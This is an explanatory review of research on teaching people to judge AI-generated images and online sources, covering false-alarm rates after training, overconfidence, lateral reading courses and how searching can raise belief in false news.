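The table compares how training affected the false alarm rate. Some figures are rough calculations from published averages, and the experiments used different pictures.

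| Source | Training | False alarm rate, without → with training | Accuracy on real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues | Telltale signs in faces | 22% → 37% | Worse |
| Doornbos | Looking at labelled pictures | 33% → 44% | Worse |
| Geissler and colleagues, second sample | Flaw-spotting game | 17% → 25% | Worse |
| Chen and colleagues | Three lessons about faces, combined | 36% → 41% | Worse |
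| Gray and colleagues, ordinary ability | Telltale signs and practice | 46% → 51% | Slightly worse |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | Same lesson | 37% → 36% | About the same |
| Geissler and colleagues, both samples | Annotated examples | 16% → 20%, then 17% → 17% | Unclear |
| Hulzebosch and colleagues | Feedback | 25% → 25% | About the same |
| Kamali and colleagues | Expert lesson for analysts | 36% → 33% | Slightly better, may be chance |
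| Hoq and colleagues | Feedback on edited photographs | 43% → 30% | Better |

Even without training, people called between 16% and 46% of the real pictures fake, and training often increased that share. The clearest improvement came from feedback on edited photographs, but that improvement may not carry over to images that are entirely AI-generated.

### Why some lessons raise suspicion and others don't

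The evidence is mixed on whether adding real pictures to a lesson keeps people from doubting real media. Chen and colleagues found that lessons worked better when they included real faces. But Doornbos showed people labelled pictures, half of them real, and they still mistook real pictures for AI-generated ones more often than the untrained group did.

Feedback may matter more. In both experiments in the table where people received feedback throughout the test, false alarms stayed level or fell, perhaps because people found out whenever they had wrongly doubted a real picture. Researchers could test this by giving the same lesson in four versions, with or without real pictures and with or without feedback, but everyone would need to take a final test without feedback.

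The proportion of fakes in the test probably doesn't explain much of the variation, because it was about half in most of these experiments. Geissler and colleagues used AI-generated pictures for two thirds of their test, yet their untrained participants had the lowest false alarm rates in the table. Giving trained and untrained people tests with 5%, 20% or 50% fakes would show how much the proportion matters.

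The results may also depend on who takes part. Before their lesson, intelligence analysts with no experience of digital forensics called about 44% of real photographs AI-generated, compared with roughly 29% to 32% among those with some experience. Kamali and colleagues found a similar gap between analysts who rarely used generative AI (about 41%) and those who used it daily (about 19%). Each group contained only around ten people, so the exact figures are unreliable. If the pattern is real, beginners need at least as much practice at recognising real photographs as at detecting fakes.

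### Teaching people what to trust

Hoes and colleagues designed some of their posts to avoid spreading doubt. One set of tips explained how to recognise balanced reporting as well as biased reporting, and one news item told readers that misinformation was not widespread. Both still lowered belief in true statements in the United States and Poland. The usual tips on spotting misinformation didn't significantly lower it in either country, although the difference between the two sets could be due to chance. More than a third of participants failed a question checking whether they had taken in the message, so the changes to the posts may have been too subtle.

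Lessons about pictures can be more concrete. DISCERN-AI, the face training that reportedly lowered false alarms, teaches signs that a face is real as well as signs that it is AI-generated. The analysts' lesson taught them to ask whether a picture showed any evidence of AI, and whether it showed anything AI usually can't produce. The second question can give them a reason to accept a picture as real.

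However, signs of authenticity can go out of date, as signs of AI do, and outdated ones may be more dangerous. If a new model can produce something that people think only a camera can capture, people will have a reason to trust its fakes.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

Some extra doubt makes sense when AI-generated pictures become more common. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to work out how much. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, the best response criterion is:

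c = ln[(R ÷ A) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed fake)] ÷ d′

R is the share of pictures that are real, A is the share that are AI-generated, and ln is the natural logarithm. As AI-generated pictures become more common, or missing one becomes more harmful, the best value of c falls and people should say "fake" more readily. If half of all pictures are AI-generated and missing a fake is as bad as calling a real picture fake, the best value is zero.

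In Geissler and colleagues' first sample, people who had just seen the annotated examples had a d′ of about 1.49 and a c of about 0.09. That level of suspicion would be right if slightly under half of all pictures were AI-generated and missing a fake were as bad as doubting a real photograph. If only one picture in ten were AI-generated, it would be right only if missing a fake were about eight times as bad. At that rate, the untrained group's level of suspicion would be right only if missing a fake were about six times as bad.

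A ratio of eight might suit a bank checking identity photographs, but it seems too high for someone looking at a friend's holiday pictures. People may also be less suspicious at home than in a test, so these figures don't prove that the lesson would make them too suspicious in daily life.

Nobody can apply the formula precisely without knowing how many of the pictures people see are AI-generated, and the available estimates don't measure this. An article from UC Davis mentions a 2025 report that AI had generated 52% of the articles posted online, but that figure includes every published article, and most people never see most of them.

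What people do with their doubt matters too. Waiting for a second source before sharing a picture of a flood does little harm. Doubt becomes excessive when someone rejects the picture outright, or still calls it fake after independent photographs and local reports have confirmed the flood.

### Confidence that outruns skill

A lesson can raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. The people Chen and colleagues taught became worse at judging real faces but stayed just as confident about them. Someone with such misplaced confidence may feel no need to check before accusing another person of posting a fake.

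Experience may have a similar effect. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. People who used AI tools, worked in media or had experience of editing pictures were not detectably more accurate, but the confidence ratings suggested that the more experienced groups might be overconfident. Participants recognised about 64% of the AI-generated pictures, but only 29% of those from the image generator FLUX.1-dev. People who can spot pictures from most generators could therefore be too confident about spotting those from a more realistic one.

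Pavão suggests that people overrate their skill because they remember their correct guesses and never notice many of the fakes that fooled them. This hypothesis would also apply to real pictures, since someone who dismisses a genuine photograph and scrolls on will rarely find out they were wrong. Feedback could correct overconfidence in both cases, and in the Czech experiment on AI-generated text it brought confidence closer to accuracy.

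In Verasight's survey, only 16% of Americans were very confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, and 34% were not confident. A general warning about overconfidence might therefore discourage people who already doubt themselves. A short test with answers would show each person how far to trust their own judgement.

### The burden on individuals

Even accurate checking takes time. At the intelligence analysts' average of 27 seconds a picture, checking 200 pictures a day would take an hour and a half. People therefore have to choose which pictures to check, and most lessons on telltale signs do little to help them choose.

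Cindy Shen, a professor of communication at UC Davis, argues that believing what we see was useful because it saved mental effort. If everyone has to be sceptical by default, each person has to spend effort on a problem they didn't cause. She compares AI-generated junk and misinformation to pollution in a reservoir, where a few people can spoil the water for everybody. Shen teaches media literacy herself, but she thinks that teaching it is not enough and that a focus on training can hide the responsibility of the platforms that carry the material and may profit from it.

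This argument is about who should bear the burden of constant scepticism, and her group's recent studies don't measure that burden. One examined over 28,000 AI-generated pictures from Instagram. Even the most lifelike had implausible physical features, impossible behaviour or fantastical settings. Such signs could make checking quicker, but the collection may leave out the most convincing fakes because it contains only images that researchers had already identified as AI-generated. The other study produced a media literacy scale that separates knowledge from skill and includes objective tests as well as self-ratings. Researchers could use such a scale to find out whether training improves people's skills or only their opinion of them.

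Even if Shen is right, training can still be useful, because people have to judge the pictures that platforms miss. But the argument counts against treating training as a substitute for action by platforms and governments. Such action can also suppress true information. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods penalises people and platforms for sharing content deemed false or misleading, and critics say ministers can use it to silence them.

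## Does teaching people to check the source work better?

When professional fact-checkers land on an unfamiliar web page, they soon open new tabs to find out who runs the site and what others say about it, which researchers call lateral reading. College students tend to stay on the page and judge it by its logo, references and general appearance, according to *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021).

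SIFT, a popular version of the method, has four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context (*Can You Tell Me?*, a 2026 paper on AI assistants that support human judgement). A related habit, "click restraint", means reading through the search results before opening any.

Checking the source does not depend on visible flaws, and it can also expose an authentic photograph with a false caption, which someone looking only for signs of AI would accept.

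### Checking one picture

On the night of the earthquake, someone might have seen the picture that seemed to show the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly broken, with a caption blaming the earthquake.

They could start by uploading the picture to a reverse image search, which looks for copies and similar images. An older copy from another town would prove the caption false, whether or not AI made the picture. An older photograph of the same bridge, intact and from exactly the same angle, would suggest that someone had edited that photograph to make the picture. Finding nothing would show very little, because a genuine photograph taken ten minutes earlier would have no older copies either. Finding fifty copies wouldn't show that the picture was real, because fifty people can repost the same fake.

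The next step is to look for other reports. A search for the bridge and the earthquake would confirm the earthquake, which makes the picture more plausible but doesn't show that the bridge was damaged. Better evidence would be a second photograph from another angle, a local reporter at the scene or a statement from Network Rail. Late at night, the absence of such reports would mean little, but by noon the next day it would be strong evidence against the picture. News that trains had stopped might have misled people by seeming to confirm the damage, when the trains had stopped because of the picture.

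The last step is to check the file for provenance data or a watermark. Some cameras and image generators attach a signed record of the file's origin and later edits, known as Content Credentials. Some generators also hide a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, in the picture itself. A watermark from an AI tool is strong evidence that AI made or altered the picture, though it may not show how much. An intact camera record is good evidence that a particular device took the picture, but someone can photograph a screen, and the caption can still be false.

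Missing provenance data does not show that a picture is fake. Most cameras don't add a provenance record, and the record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to a platform. Suppose that half of all suspicious pictures are AI-generated, and that 2% of the real ones and none of the AI-generated ones carry a camera record. Finding no camera record would then raise the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50% to only about 50.5%.

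A missing watermark doesn't show that a picture is real. Geissler and colleagues note that many AI-generated images have no watermark or too little metadata for reliable detection. If 40% of AI-generated pictures carried a readable watermark, finding none on a picture with a 50% chance of being AI-generated would lower that chance to about 38%.

Someone who had taken all three steps that night might still not have known whether the bridge was damaged, in which case the right answer would have been "unconfirmed."

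### What courses have achieved

Most of the evidence on teaching these habits concerns websites and news, not AI-generated media. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. The teaching improved results by 0.42 standard deviations on average. Teaching lateral reading improved them by 0.55, which would put the average student who was taught it ahead of about 71% of those who weren't.

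Lateral reading's advantage over the other approaches is uncertain, because it was significant only at the study's lenient 10% threshold (p = 0.093). Across all approaches, the teaching improved search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations but credibility judgements by only 0.29, so people seem to learn the procedure better than they learn to reach the right answer. Results also varied so much that the expected effect in a new study of lateral reading ranges from slight harm to a very large benefit.

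A 2021 study by Brodsky and colleagues tested a fairly thorough course in lateral reading. Four instructors at an American university each taught it to some of their classes and not to others. The 136 students who took it had three sessions on the method, including reverse image search, then three practice sessions and some online homework. Another 94 students had the usual civics lessons.

One test problem showed students a photograph of either flowers that had supposedly mutated near the Fukushima nuclear plant or beetles stuck to the roof of a dog's mouth, depending on their class. The flower post deserved little trust and the beetle picture more, so general suspicion would not have worked for both. About two weeks after the practice sessions, 28.7% of the taught students looked for outside evidence and reached the right judgement, compared with 1.1% of the others.

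That is a large gain from almost nothing, but more than 70% of the students who were taught still didn't manage it. The taught students averaged about one success across four problems of different kinds. The scoring also exaggerates the difference in judgement, because students who judged a picture correctly without looking anything up did not get full marks.

Another school course, tested in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), gave American high school students six lessons over three months. According to Edutopia, 499 students took part and about half had the lessons. In one task, students had to find out who was behind a professional-looking website about the minimum wage. Those who had the lessons improved significantly at judging credibility.

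In Canada, 2,278 middle and high school students took a course called CTRL-F (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*). Use of lateral reading rose from 11% before the course to 59% after it, according to the programme's own web page, *The Evidence*. Students used it just as much about six weeks later, according to a press release on Newswire.ca, *New Canadian CTRL-F program significantly boosts students' ability to spot misinformation*. The delayed test covered 994 of the students. This is some of the best evidence that a checking habit can last, but it shows that students used the method, not that they reached the right answer. Fendt and colleagues criticise the study for combining the two in one score, so that students could get the lowest mark despite reaching the right conclusion.

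The effects of shorter lessons have not lasted as well. Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, tested a half-hour fact-checking workshop at a Swedish school. Earlier research had found a benefit of 0.65 standard deviations soon after the same workshop. Three months later, the 182 students who had taken it were not significantly better at judging two Facebook posts than 79 who hadn't. 13% of the workshop students said they had used a tool such as Google or reverse image search during the test, compared with 12% before the workshop. The researchers had planned for about 1,000 students but could match the results of only 459 across all their groups, so they could have missed a modest effect.

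The largest trial of adults, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, had a similar outcome. It tested two interventions on a nationally representative sample of 2,666 people in Germany. One taught lateral reading about news outlets, and the other taught people to search for evidence on specific claims. Both slightly improved people's ability to tell credible from non-credible information, though some of the improvements could be due to chance. Two weeks later, every group had improved, including the control group, and there was no longer a detectable difference between them.

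| Source | Teaching | Last test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodsky and colleagues, US college | Six class sessions and homework | About two weeks after the practice sessions | 28.7% checked a photograph and judged it correctly, against 1.1% |
| Wineburg and colleagues, US high schools | Six lessons over three months | End of the study | Significantly better at judging credibility |
| Brodsky and colleagues, Canadian schools | CTRL-F course | About six weeks | No decline in the use of lateral reading |
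| Nygren and Efimova, Swedish school | Half-hour workshop and discussion | Three months | No significant benefit |
| *Boosting Media Literacy*, German adults | Lateral reading or search strategy | Two weeks | No distinguishable benefit |

The longer courses did better, but the studies of them also measured different outcomes, so length may not be the whole reason. In the studies that Fendt and colleagues combined, the benefit of teaching lateral reading rose by about 0.10 standard deviations for each extra 100 minutes. Few of those studies tested anyone again after a delay.

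### When searching makes people believe false news

Telling people to search online without teaching them how can make them more likely to believe false news. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. More people believed the false articles when the researchers encouraged or required them to search first.

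In the first and fifth experiments, the researchers compared people told to search to a separate group who were not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
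| 2. Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. Before and after, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Belief in true articles also rose, so searching seems to have made people more willing to believe what they had read, whereas some lessons on telltale signs make people more suspicious. In the two experiments with separate groups, belief in true articles rose at least as much as belief in false ones, so there is no sign that people became worse at telling them apart. The before-and-after experiments are more worrying. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to false.

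The proposed explanation is that people encounter "data voids", topics on which a search turns up little reliable information. Unreliable sites often copy one another's stories, while reputable outlets may never mention those stories. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's searches and Google's results. The results included at least one unreliable news site for 38% of those checking a false article and 15% of those checking a true one.

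Search terms seem to matter a great deal. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline or address, so the search terms may not account for the whole difference.

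People who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe false articles than those who hadn't searched, so good search results apparently didn't correct their mistakes. Aslett and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove cause and effect, because people's own searches determined which results they saw.

Other evidence suggests that searching doesn't have to backfire. The German trial found no sign of backfire among adults who had learned a search strategy, and the strategy increased their trust in trustworthy sources. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found that 104 viewers rated misleading videos about a third of a standard deviation less credible after searching online. Those ratings cover only misleading videos, so searching might also have lowered trust in accurate ones. False claims about COVID-19 may also have been easier to check by the time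 of this study than in June 2020, when Aslett and colleagues ran their fourth experiment.

None of these studies tested searches about AI-generated pictures, but the same problem could arise. A reverse image search may lead to several sites that carry a fake with the same false caption. Searching for the caption's exact words could make this worse, so it is safer to search for the place and event in neutral terms, then check whether the reports come from independent sources.

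### Do people check without being told to?

People seem to check less than they say they do. Aslett and colleagues cite a survey in which most internet users said they checked facts online at least once a day. Yet before their civics course, only 7% of the American students looked beyond the page and reached the right judgement on at least one of four problems, although the test was online and they could have opened another tab. In Sweden, 12% to 14% of students said they had used any tool in the first test. These students knew they had to judge credibility, so even fewer probably check during ordinary browsing.

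A course might change people's habit of checking sources as well as their skill at it. In the German trial, measures of behaviour suggested that people in both trained groups searched for more information. The Swedish workshop had no such effect after three months.

Few experiments have tested how ordinary people use provenance tools, or whether they look for provenance data without being told to. A useful experiment would show people a feed in which some pictures carry Content Credentials, without mentioning the credentials, and record who opens them. It would also need to test whether people wrongly treat pictures without credentials as fake.

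AI assistants could make checking easier because they can search several sources at once. In the four-week study by Rani and colleagues, however, a chatbot's help raised people's accuracy while they were using it but didn't measurably improve their skill afterwards. An assistant that searches the web can also run into a data void, where few reliable sources are available, and a user who sees only its answer may not notice how weak the sources are.

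### Longer AI literacy courses and the 2029 test

Questionnaires that ask people to rate their own AI literacy are a weak way to test whether a course worked. A review that Kamali and colleagues cite found little evidence that the scores change when people's skills do, so a rise after a course could reflect confidence alone. In the Swedish study, students' confidence did not predict how well they judged news.

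The art lesson in that study is a good example of what a course could teach about pictures. Students learned to recognise different degrees of manipulation, run a reverse image search, compare a picture with other sources and consider who had published it. They also manipulated images themselves. The researchers found no significant long-term benefit to performance, but only 21 students with usable results had taken this lesson, and the test was about news in general.

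Adults have had fewer chances to learn to check sources. Only five of the 64 studies that Fendt and colleagues combined took place outside schools and universities, and most participants were between 10 and 30 years old. The effect did not depend on age within that range. Older adults may first need help with basic internet skills, which some lateral reading courses teach.

Better data on teenagers should come from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. In May 2025, the OECD and the European Commission published a draft AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, with a final version planned for 2026. It describes what pupils should know and be able to do, including deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. The framework is a guide for designing lessons and doesn't test whether they work.

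The OECD plans to test media and AI literacy in PISA 2029 with tasks in a simulated online environment. The results should show how well pupils in different countries perform, rather than how skilled they believe they are, and could show which groups need the most help. But PISA tests each pupil only once, so it can't show whether a particular course caused a high score or how long a skill lasts. A general score also may not show how well pupils recognise AI-generated pictures. No results will be available until at least 2029, and image generators will have changed again by then.

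### A minute or a glance

Fendt and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can check a source in about a minute. A beginner will need longer, and a breaking story may take hours to resolve. A glance takes about a second, and the intelligence analysts' careful inspections took about 27 seconds.

Geissler and colleagues rightly object that reverse image search takes time and effort, and that people have to repeat it for every suspicious picture, but people also have to repeat a careful visual inspection each time. Checking the source takes someone with practice perhaps half a minute longer, and it can be much more informative when the event is public and other people were there.

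Nobody can check the source of every picture in a feed, but checking three pictures that someone wants to share would take only three minutes. It therefore makes sense to choose which pictures to check by what depends on them. Someone about to share a picture, send money, publish a story or accuse a person can check first, even if the picture looks ordinary.

Visual inspection is more useful when there is nothing to search for, as with a stranger's profile photograph or a picture of a private event. An obvious flaw may be enough to show that the picture is fake, but finding none doesn't show that it is real. Private messages often allow a different source check. Someone who receives a voice message from a relative asking for money can call that relative on a number they already have. This takes about a minute and works however realistic the voice is.
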